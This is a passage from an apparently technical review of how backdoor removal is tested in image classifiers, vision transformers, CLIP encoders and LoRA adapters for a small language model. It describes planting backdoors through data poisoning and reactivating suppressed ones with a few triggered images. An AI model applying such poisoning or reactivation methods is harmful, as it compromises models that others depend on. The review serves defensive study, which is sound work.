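To test whether the backdoor was gone or only suppressed, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained purified models on data that included a few triggered images labelled with the target class. Four of the five authors had also developed FST. On CIFAR-10, they retrained for five epochs on 1,000 images, using one triggered image for the Blended attack, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The rest were clean, to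 preserve clean accuracy.

They gave the same treatment to two reference models. One had never had a backdoor. The other was a backdoored model that had gone through "exact purification", meaning fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and the correct label, which is possible only for an experimenter who knows the trigger. The table gives the average ASR over the four attacks for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, and PAM is the remedy that Min and colleagues propose.

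| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining | Range over attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% to 8.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.7% to 8.3% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% to 100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2% to 100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6% to 100% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5% to 100% |
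| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% to 100% |

ASR before retraining was a poor predictor of ASR afterwards. FST had the lowest ASR of any purifier before retraining and the second highest after it. Its clean accuracy on the BadNets model barely moved, from 93.89% to 93.92%, so a user monitoring only clean accuracy would not have noticed the change in ASR.

Recovery was less uniform in other settings. On ResNet-50, I-BAU's ASR rose to 98.49% for Blended but only to 17.94% for BadNets. At a 1% poisoning rate, ANP's ASR for Blended rose from 0.29% to 0.82%, below what the never-backdoored model reached. Testing recovery on one attack and one architecture is therefore as unreliable as measuring ASR on one of each.

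### How far purification moved the weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues measured ASR along the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁, at the points (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until t fell below 0.2, where the mixture is more than 80% backdoored model. With the existing methods, ASR had already passed 20% in the half of the line nearer the backdoored model. They conclude that these methods stop as soon as ASR is low, at a point where a little retraining can restore the backdoor. This agrees with the observation behind D3 that fine-tuning does not move the weights far enough.

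Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to push the model further along the line. At each training step, it computes the gradient at a point shifted from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones,

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖,

and uses that gradient to update W. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so training still has something to correct there after the ASR at W has become low. The training data are clean images plus images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled.

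A larger step size ρ makes the backdoor less likely to return after retraining but lowers clean accuracy. For Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after retraining from 33.29% to 0.30%, and clean accuracy after purification from 94.03% to 91.99%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks in their CIFAR-10 results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They suggest that the defender could instead choose ρ to keep clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%.

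However, distance alone does not explain recovery. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters for the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they added random noise to a backdoored adapter until its weights were 2.3 times their original overall size, one epoch of training on five triggered examples still gave an ASR of 100%. When they rotated the weights at random, which kept the size the same, ASR after one epoch was zero.

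ASR recovered more when more of the adapter's internal response to the trigger remained. With 58% of the response remaining, ASR returned to 100% in one epoch. With 23% remaining, it reached 41.7%, and with 12%, it stayed at zero. A purifier therefore has to move the weights in directions that affect the trigger response. None of these recovery studies tested D3, so it is unknown whether its larger weight changes help.

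### Measuring what remains inside the network

Retraining reveals a surviving backdoor indirectly. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the networks' internal responses instead. They picked out the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger and recorded the responses of the same neurons in the purified model and in a clean one. For each layer, they calculated how similar these responses were to those of the backdoored model. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

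(S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S is the similarity to the backdoored model. A value of 0 means that the purified model resembles the clean one, and 1 means that it responds to triggered images just as the backdoored model does.

The coefficient stayed well above zero for all six methods examined, including those with an ASR close to zero. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and high for FST. The researchers suggest that the first three methods resemble adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to perturbed images, while FST mainly cuts the connection at the final layer. This fits the retraining results for FST, where the backdoors returned almost completely, but not those for I-BAU, where they returned even more readily.

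The coefficient probably exaggerates how much of the backdoor is left. A purified model starts from the backdoored weights, so many of its neurons keep their old roles, including roles unrelated to the trigger. The clean model was trained separately, so the neuron in the same position may do something else. A backdoored model after exact purification would be a useful extra reference, because it starts from the same weights as the purified model.

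Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that slightly altered versions of the original trigger could make many purified models predict the target class again. The attack usually worked better on models with a higher coefficient.

### Why the test needs a model that never had a backdoor

A model without a backdoor can also learn a trigger quickly, since the trigger is a consistent pattern paired with a single label. Min and colleagues used only five BadNets images on CIFAR-10 because ten would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. For Blended, a single triggered image raised the clean model's ASR from 0.90% to 8.12%.

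The length of the test matters just as much. Fu and Gao fine-tuned several models on the same five triggered examples and measured ASR after each epoch:

| Starting model | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model that never had a backdoor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on harmless data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

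The purified adapter clearly differs from the two controls after one epoch, but after three, all of them have an ASR of 100%. An evaluator who measured only after three epochs, and without the controls, might attribute the entire ASR to a surviving backdoor.

Results from altered triggers require the same caution. On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers of Zhu, Liang and Wu succeeded on 93.9% of images when the attacker had full access to the purified models, but they also succeeded on 85.0% when the model had never had a backdoor. Small image classifiers are easy to fool with perturbations of any kind. The average for purified models also includes several that Neural Cleanse had failed to purify, and the models purified with I-BAU averaged 84.8%, no higher than the clean ones. The evidence that backdoors survive purification is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the triggers succeeded on 71.0% of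 images for purified models and 39.8% for clean ones.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* introduces OrthoPurify, which removes the weight directions associated with the backdoor. The paper retrains purified models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models purified with Fine-Pruning and CLP returned to a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while OrthoPurify's ASR rose more slowly. The paper concludes that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. This would be convincing if OrthoPurify's curve matched that of a model that never had a backdoor, but the comparison doesn't include one.

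A clean model is a better control if it is purified with the same method before the recovery test. Purification could make any network easier to retrain, for instance by resetting a layer or by damaging features that would otherwise make retraining harder, and an unpurified control would miss this effect. Min and colleagues apparently retrained their clean model without purifying it, since its accuracy and starting ASR do not vary with the purification method.

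### Purifiers designed to resist recovery

PAM did well in its inventors' own tests, but less well when another team tested it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind FT-SAM) presents a competing method called BI-BAU. BI-BAU searches for perturbations that activate the backdoor's features but leave the image recognisable, then trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Additional loss terms encourage changes to the weights that matter for the perturbed images and discourage changes to those that matter for clean ones.

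They tested the methods on ten attacks with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the retraining test from Min and colleagues. All figures are averages over the ten attacks:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR after purification | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 90.32% | 97.00% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
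| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

PAM relies on the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these are poor when the backdoor shares many features with the clean classes. That could explain why PAM's ASR for the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus was about 70% after retraining. It doesn't explain BadNets, where PAM's ASR rose to 58.10% in this comparison but only to 3.90% in the original paper. The results for ANP on BadNets also differ, with ASR returning to 100% in the original paper but only to 3.60% here. The implementations or settings must differ substantially, so the figures are comparable only within one study.

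Excluding Refool, which uses reflections as its trigger, ASR after retraining averages 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for fine-tuning with the real trigger. With Refool included, the averages are much closer, at 12.48% and 10.04%, because fine-tuning with the real trigger still left Refool's ASR at 70.80%. BI-BAU was weakest against SIG, where ASR rose from 0.46% to 33.77%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about six points on average, which many users would find too much.

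Fu and Gao propose a purifier for adapters that removes six directions from each adapted layer and puts directions from a harmless adapter in their place. ASR was still zero after one epoch of the recovery test. After two epochs it was 25.0%, compared with 41.7% for an adapter trained only on harmless data, a difference of two prompts out of 12. On 50 prompts with three random seeds, the purified adapter reached 43.3% and the harmless one 42.0%. The method therefore appears to match a harmless adapter, but the defender needs a harmless adapter to use it.

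So far, each of these purifiers' best results come from the paper that introduced it. PAM is the only one that a separate team retested in these studies, and that team was promoting a rival method.

### Measuring ASR after ordinary fine-tuning

The recovery tests put the trigger back into the training data, but the team's own photographs will probably not contain it. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor further, as it did for BadNets in TrojanZoo's experiments, or leave it almost unchanged. The retraining studies above do not measure which of these happens to a purified model, so a benchmark has to measure it.

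Results from unpurified models suggest that the architecture will matter. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), an attack paper, places a backdoor in a network's final layers. Fine-tuning those layers for 20 epochs on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images lowered ASR from 93.5% to 40.3% on ResNet-18, but ASR never fell below 99% on a simple convolutional network or a vision transformer. The convolutional network's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one epoch, close to the 80.2% of a clean model, so the repair would have looked successful to a user without the trigger.

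ASR can also drop because the model is damaged more generally. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoored model that controls a robot arm. The attack succeeded in 86.4% of episodes before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. But the robot also became worse at its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the robot couldn't complete the movement. Clean performance should therefore be reported alongside ASR at every stage.

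If the downstream task has new classes, the original target class may no longer exist. The evaluator can then compare predictions for the same images with and without the trigger, and find the class whose share of predictions rises most with the trigger. Some class's share will always rise a little by chance, so the increase is meaningful only when compared with the result of the same calculation on the control model.

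### A protocol for testing removal

The following procedure combines these measurements, using substitute models with a known backdoor.

1. Train a backdoored model and a clean model with the same architecture, data and training settings.
2. Purify both with the same method, strength and clean set.
3. Measure ASR and clean accuracy on both.
4. Fine-tune a copy of each on clean data from the downstream task, and measure again after several different numbers of epochs.
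5. Run a short recovery test on fresh copies of the models from step 2, and on copies of the fine-tuned models from step 4 if the classes are the same.

The evaluator should fix the number of triggered images and the length of the recovery test before looking at any purified backdoored model. A reasonable rule is to use the strongest test that still leaves the purified clean model with an ASR below 10%. Running the test once with no triggered images also helps, because it shows how much the additional training alone changes ASR.

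The main result is the rise in ASR on the backdoored model minus the rise on the control. In the ResNet-18 results of Min and colleagues, ASR for Blended rose by 54.6 points after ANP and by 7.2 points on the clean control model, a difference of 47.4 points. After PAM, it rose by 1.0 point, a difference of −6.2.

A negative value can reflect learned resistance to the trigger rather than more complete removal of the backdoor. PAM trains on images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, so it can teach the model to resist the trigger, which a clean model is never trained to do. Exact purification does the same with the real trigger. This resistance is valuable to a defender, but it doesn't prove that the old pathway has disappeared.

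The recovery test adds little computing time, since five epochs on 1,000 images amount to a tenth of one ordinary epoch on CIFAR-10. The small-team grid described earlier already includes purified clean models, so the team can use those as controls instead of training new ones. It does have to test each control with every trigger it uses on the backdoored models.

### Whether the attacker could do this

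One objection to the recovery test is that it gives the attacker more access than the threat model allows. Someone who can retrain the purified model could plant a new backdoor, and it would hardly matter whether that took five images or fifty. Min and colleagues themselves say that being able to change a purified model's weights is impractical in the real world.

That would answer the question for a model whose weights never change again. But if a team fine-tunes its checkpoint, an attacker can reactivate a suppressed backdoor without direct access to the weights, by getting a few triggered images with the target label into the training data. In the CIFAR-10 test, between one and ten such images per thousand were enough. This is realistic if the team collects photographs from the web or from users, but much less so if it takes and labels them all itself.

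There is also some evidence about attackers who can only submit images and see the model's output. Min and colleagues found that small changes to triggered images raised ASR by an average of 66 points across the purified models. However, they found these changes using a retuned copy of the purified model, and making that copy requires the weights. When they used changes prepared for one purification method on models purified with others, the average ASR was 32.1%.

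Zhu, Liang and Wu's query-only results include clean models as a control. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 59.9% on purified models and 57.0% on clean ones, so the old backdoor gave the attacker almost no advantage. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR was 40.8% on purified models and 14.0% on clean ones, so the old backdoor gave the attacker a clear advantage.

A benchmark should therefore report recovery separately from ASR, not combine the two in one score. For a frozen classifier behind an interface, ASR with the original and slightly altered triggers matters more than recovery. For a checkpoint that others will fine-tune on data they haven't fully checked, a method with an ASR of 3% and little excess recovery is better than one whose ASR is 0.5% but returns to 90% after fine-tuning on a few images.

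## Why results change on vision transformers and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on purification, including the recovery tests, comes from small images and a few related architectures. Abad and colleagues found in their review that researchers had tested over 73% of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. A typical paper covers three datasets and one to three types of model, most often from the ResNet family.

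The review's introduction gives 73% as the share of defenses tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion gives it as the share tested only on those two datasets. The second version is hard to reconcile with a typical count of three datasets, so the first is safer to quote.

### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers pass information between the tokens. They tested every defense with its published default settings against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, although the last two did not work on ImageNet-1K.

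NAD and PDB were the two best defenses on the smaller datasets. PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training, so a team that has only the finished checkpoint can't use it. On MNIST, both kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and lowered ASR to between 10% and 18%, depending on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, NAD left the convolutional networks with an ASR of about 25% and a clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

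The results on ImageNet-1K were very different. These are averages over attacks and architectures at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Defense | What it works on | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Finished model | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Finished model | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | Training process | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
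| CBD | Training process | 46.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% | 58.9% |
| Metasift | Data before training | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| BadExpert | Inputs during use | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |

NAD and I-BAU, the two methods that work on an already trained model, both reduced accuracy so severely that the model was useless. This happened on all four architectures, so using a ResNet instead of a transformer would not have helped.

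Metasift was the only defense that combined a low ASR with high accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Its clean accuracy ranged from about 66% to 80% across architectures. However, it needs the training data, which the team doesn't have.

Metasift's results are also odd, because it nearly ruined the classifier on CIFAR-100, supposedly the easier dataset. Pretraining may explain this. ImageNet-1K runs timed out after 24 hours at most, which is very little time to train a ViT-B/16 from scratch, so the ImageNet models probably started from public pretrained weights. Fine-tuning clean pretrained weights on a small clean subset would almost automatically give high accuracy and no backdoor, while a network that had to learn CIFAR-100 from a small subset would remain weak. If so, the ImageNet result is poor evidence that Metasift scales.

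### A consistency score that rewards collapse

Abad and colleagues use the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defense's ASR varies between datasets. For each experiment e, they calculate the mean ASR over the datasets, μ(e), and then the distance between that mean and the ASR on each dataset i. MADS is the average distance over E experiments and D datasets:

MADS = (1 / (E × D)) Σₑ Σᵢ |ASR(e, i) − μ(e)|

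A low MADS means that ASR is similar on every dataset, even if that ASR is high. If a purifier leaves an ASR of 2%, 4% and 30% on three datasets, the mean is 12%, the distances from the mean are 10, 8 and 18 points, and MADS is their average, 12 points. A method that makes every classifier always predict one non-target class has an ASR of 0% on all three datasets, so its MADS is a perfect 0. A method that leaves every model unchanged, with an ASR of 98% each time, also has a MADS of 0.

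This problem affects the published scores. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had a MADS near zero, and none of them gave a usable result on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU's clean accuracy there was between 1.0% and 2.1%. Abad and colleagues write that Trap and Replace's clean accuracy also fell to near zero, but their results by poisoning rate show it between 12.4% and 14.7%, which is still far too low for most uses.

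PDB failed completely on ImageNet-1K, so an evaluator has to decide how to score the missing result. If PDB left an ASR of 10% on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-100, its MADS over those two datasets would be 9 points. Including ImageNet-1K as unpurified, with an ASR of 74%, would raise the MADS to about 24. Evaluators who report MADS should therefore include failed runs and give the clean accuracy on each dataset beside the score.

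### The smaller drop in BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench's largest dataset is Tiny ImageNet, where results are bad but less extreme. With PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues found that most defenses had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. They conclude that researchers need to test defenses on larger datasets. Most of these purified models kept their clean accuracy, so surviving backdoors were probably a more common problem than ruined classifiers, unlike in the ImageNet-1K results for NAD and I-BAU.

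DER is not well suited to comparing architectures on Tiny ImageNet because it penalizes a collapsed model less if the model's accuracy was low to begin with. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy on this dataset is 44.94% for VGG19-BN, 66.11% for ConvNeXt-tiny and 76.98% for ViT-B/16. If purification lowered ASR from 100% to 0% but left a model that gives every image the same label, DER would be about 0.78 for VGG19-BN and 0.62 for ViT-B/16.

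The paper's analysis of architectures covers attacks on the three convolutional networks and includes little about defenses on transformers. Wu and colleagues' online leaderboard lists each defense's scores on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard's CIFAR-100 page as evidence that defenses which work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers.

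### What changes inside a transformer

ANP, EP and BNP rely on batch-normalization layers, so they can't run in their usual form on vision transformers, which normally use layer normalization. After training, batch normalization rescales each channel with a stored mean and variance estimated over many training images, whereas layer normalization calculates a new mean and variance for each input and doesn't store them.

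For ANP, this is more a limit of the implementation than of the idea. Researchers can measure a network's sensitivity to weight changes with any kind of normalization, so they could rewrite ANP for transformers. But the rewritten method would need new settings, and ANP's results on ResNets would not be evidence that it works. CLP has a similar limitation because it scores the channels of convolutional layers.

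Pruning methods also assume that a backdoor is concentrated in particular neurons. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a feature in a transformer may instead be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of values spread over many neurons. Deleting neurons one by one may then damage several ordinary features without removing the backdoor.

To test whether a single direction controls the backdoor, they used ViT-B/16 checkpoints from BackdoorBench. They ran each model on pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in its internal values. This gives a direction r, here scaled to length 1. They then removed r from every weight matrix W that writes to the transformer's residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to:

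W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, the outputs of the edited layers have no component along r. The averages below cover the 33 models that started with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
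| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |

ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, which survived. A defender can't use this procedure, because finding r requires the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues do not present it as a defense. It is still a useful reference for what purification could achieve. On these transformers, there is usually a change to the weights that stops the attack and lowers average clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The difficulty is finding it without the trigger. The edited models were not retrained, so the backdoors might return in a recovery test.

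The same study helps explain why defenses designed for transformers often fail against attacks that don't use a patch trigger. Two such defenses look for unusual patterns of attention, which are easiest to find when the trigger sits in one part of the image. With Blended, each image patch contains a different piece of the trigger, so the early layers have to recognise different features in different tokens. Information about the trigger then reaches the token used for the final prediction, usually over two or three later layers. The exact layers depend on the attack.

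### Stronger attacks and pretrained weights

Architecture also affects how well an attack works before purification. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues, the Blended attack without any defense had an average ASR of 51.24% on ResNet-18 and 99.46% on ViT-B/16. A purifier that stopped half of the successful attacks on each model would leave an ASR of about 26% on the ResNet and 50% on the transformer, so it would seem to work much worse on the transformer even though it removed the same share.

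Attacks can also be weaker on a transformer. Karayalçin and colleagues found that some of BackdoorBench's ViT-B/16 models reached an ASR of only about 40% to 70% at a 1% poisoning rate. The LF attack, which uses a trigger made of low-frequency patterns, always had an ASR below 5%.

Starting ASR doesn't explain every difference between architectures. On CIFAR-100, undefended ASR averaged over the five attacks was similar on DenseNet-121 (about 75%) and ViT-B/16 (about 77%), but Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ViT-B/16. Many other defenses also did worst on ViT-B/16 on this dataset. On MNIST, many defenses kept high clean accuracy on all three convolutional networks but lost much of it on the transformer.

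However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention layers, because ViT-B/16 is also much larger than ResNet-18 and almost certainly started from pretrained weights. It reached 91% on CIFAR-100 without an attack, 12 points more than the best convolutional network, and transformers usually need far more than 50,000 images to reach such accuracy from scratch. The differences in size and possibly pretraining, like the difference in architecture, could change how the network stores a backdoor or responds to a given learning rate.

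### Recent purifiers tested on transformers

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LMR, a purifier that relies mainly on the network's final scores, called logits, which makes it easier to use on different architectures. LMR first trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is near chance. It then treats the class that this damaged copy still tends to predict as the suspected target, c.

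LMR then returns to the original model and trains it on clean images from the other classes, with the penalty

max(0, z_c − z_other + m).

Here z_c is the logit of the suspected target, z_other is the highest logit of any other class, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once z_c is at least m below z_other, so a trigger has to raise the target's logit much further to change the prediction. Another loss term helps keep the correct class's logit above the others. Finally, LMR removes the last-layer inputs whose weights for class c changed most, then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy on that class.

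Yang and colleagues tested LMR on images of 224 by 224 pixels from ImageNet. With ResNet-34 and seven attacks, the averages were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.50% | 94.18% |
| NAD | 79.20% | 5.96% |
| I-BAU | 79.48% | 30.71% |
| LMR | 82.26% | 0.68% |

NAD and I-BAU kept almost all of their accuracy here but lost nearly all of it in the ImageNet-1K experiments. The two datasets probably differ, however. The individual clean accuracies here are multiples of 1/1,200, and the ASR values are multiples of 1/1,100. This fits a test set of 12 classes with 100 images each, with the target class excluded when measuring ASR. A clean accuracy above 82% is also much higher than a ResNet-34 normally reaches on all 1,000 classes. The results are therefore evidence about large images, but not about large numbers of classes.

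Yang and colleagues also tested parts of LMR on a pretrained ViT, apparently with the same 12 classes. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 93.09%, while the full set of loss terms lowered it to 0.91%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.33% to 92.58%. The researchers deliberately chose a low learning rate and a small clean set at which fine-tuning would fail, so this result does not show that it generally fails on transformers. The successful version of LMR used a margin of 10 instead of the 3 used in the main experiments, so the ViT result doesn't confirm that the usual setting transfers.

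Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU, the purifier that did well in the recovery tests, on a transformer. They added a classification layer to CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder and fine-tuned the whole model for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The better of two BI-BAU versions lowered clean accuracy by 5.70 points and left an average ASR of 5.08% after an attempt to reactivate the backdoor. The other lowered accuracy by 8.06 points and left an ASR of 10.27%. The better version's accuracy loss is close to the six points that BI-BAU lost on ResNet-18, so purification apparently did not reduce accuracy much more on the larger pretrained transformer.

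These results are more encouraging than the default runs, but they come from the methods' own inventors, and the datasets have few classes. LMR's and BI-BAU's transformer experiments both used far fewer than 1,000. When Min and colleagues tested NGF on a Swin transformer at a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images.

### Which causes the experiments separate

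Neither the attacks nor the transformer architecture explains the collapse of NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet-1K. Clean accuracy was just as low on models without a backdoor, at 0.1% for NAD and 1.2% for I-BAU, and the convolutional networks collapsed too. Large images alone also seem an unlikely cause, because both methods kept about 79% accuracy on the 224-pixel images of Yang and colleagues.

The evidence on the number of classes is less clear. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and the same number of training images, yet in BackdoorBench, DER falls markedly only on Tiny ImageNet. A shortage of images per class doesn't explain that fall, because a 5% clean set has as many images per class on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-100. The direction-removal experiment also worked well on Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. There could still be a problem at 1,000 classes, where a small clean set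 may give the model too little information to distinguish them.

The remaining explanations are unsuitable settings and too little optimisation, and a run with default settings can't distinguish between them. A learning rate chosen for CIFAR-10 might destroy the features of an ImageNet model. With a reasonable learning rate but too few updates, the model might not recover from an earlier step of the method. CBD has a clean accuracy of 31.2% on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K. Too little training could explain this, but so could a poor learning rate.

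Abad and colleagues caution that default settings probably understate how well several defenses can work, so the collapse does not prove that NAD or I-BAU would fail on ImageNet-1K after tuning.

Controlled comparisons could separate the causes:

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes | Architecture, image size, clean images per class |
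| Image size | The same ImageNet images at 64 and 224 pixels | Architecture, classes, clean images |
| Normalization | A ResNet with batch normalization and one with layer normalization | Pretraining data, network size |
| Attention | ConvNeXt and a vision transformer of similar size | Pretraining data, layer normalization |
| Settings | Published defaults and settings tuned on known attacks | Checkpoint, clean set, number of updates |
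| Too little optimisation | Number of updates, until clean accuracy stops rising | Checkpoint, clean set, other settings |

In the first comparison, the total number of clean images grows with the number of classes, so the evaluator should also fix the number of updates per image. ConvNeXt and vision transformers differ in more than attention, so comparing them gives only an approximate answer.

Before running any of these, an evaluator should purify one clean pretrained model with the same architecture, image size and number of classes as the suspect checkpoint. This needs no trigger, and a single run would have exposed NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K. If clean accuracy collapses, the evaluator can lower the learning rate or change the number of updates before testing backdoored models.

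## Why results change on image-text and self-supervised encoders

The experiments so far all purify classifiers, some of which are large transformers. Many public checkpoints are encoders, which have no classes. An encoder turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and other people build classifiers, search engines or chatbots on top of the encoder. The same purified encoder can therefore have different ASR and clean accuracy depending on what the evaluator attaches to it.

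### Measuring ASR without classes

If an encoder handles both images and text, the evaluator can use zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The evaluator writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and assigns each image to the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. For any image encoder, the evaluator can also freeze the weights and train a linear classifier on the embeddings, or fine-tune the whole network for a downstream task. The evaluator can also test retrieval, in which the model finds the right caption for an image in a large collection.

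These tests can give very different results. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) purified image-text models whose backdoor made them associate triggered images with bananas. For one vision transformer with a trigger of faint triangles, ASR after purification was 15.9% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet but 91.5% in retrieval on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Retrieval ASR is a looser measure because it counts an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the top five captions. Even so, it was lower for a ResNet-50 with a striped patch as its trigger, at 20.9% compared with 42.4% in zero-shot classification.

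Fine-tuning can hide the backdoor completely. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, and the ASR of BadNets fell from 99.94% to 0%. A benchmark therefore has to measure ASR before fine-tuning as well as after. Stronger attacks may survive fine-tuning, however, as Latent Backdoor did in TrojanZoo's experiments.

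An evaluator can also compare embeddings directly. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of each image with and without a Blended trigger, calculated as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.4 for a model without a backdoor and 1.62 for a backdoored one. Their purification method reduced it to 0.57 and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.71, even though supervised fine-tuning left the lower ASR. Embedding distance is useful because it needs no class list, but it can't replace ASR.

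### How a caption becomes a backdoor

CLIP, the best-known image-text model, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same length. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. If I_j and T_j are the embeddings of the j-th image and its caption, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(I_j · T_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(I_j · T_k / τ) ],

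where the sum runs over all N captions and τ is a learned setting that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching term makes each caption pick out its own image, and the contrastive loss averages the two.

To plant a backdoor, Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to 1,500 of about 3 million images and replaced their captions with ones about bananas. The images show many different things, so only the trigger consistently predicts the new captions, and the model learns to embed any image with the trigger close to captions about bananas. Even 75 poisoned images gave an ASR of 95.26%. They made up 0.0025% of the data, far below the lowest poisoning rate in BackdoorBench.

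### CleanCLIP's purification objective

CleanCLIP tries to break this link by making each encoder learn from its own kind of data. It works as follows:

1. The defender takes a set of clean image-caption pairs. In the main experiments, this was 100,000 pairs from the pretraining dataset, or about 3.3% of it.
2. For each pair, the method makes an altered image, with strong changes to colour and shape, and an altered caption, with some words changed.
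3. It calculates the ordinary contrastive loss between images and captions, L_CLIP.
4. It calculates a self-supervised loss, L_SS, which has the same form but matches each image with its own altered version, and each caption with its own.
5. It fine-tunes both encoders to lower λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_SS, with both weights set to 1 by default.

L_SS does not compare images with captions, so it rewards the image encoder for grouping images by what they show. L_CLIP keeps the two encoders aligned. Bansal and colleagues tested each part separately on a ResNet-50 model:

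| Fine-tuning loss | BadNets: zero-shot accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: zero-shot accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 19.06% | 99.94% | 18.33% | 99.45% |
| L_CLIP only | 18.49% | 99.8% | 17.83% | 99.0% |
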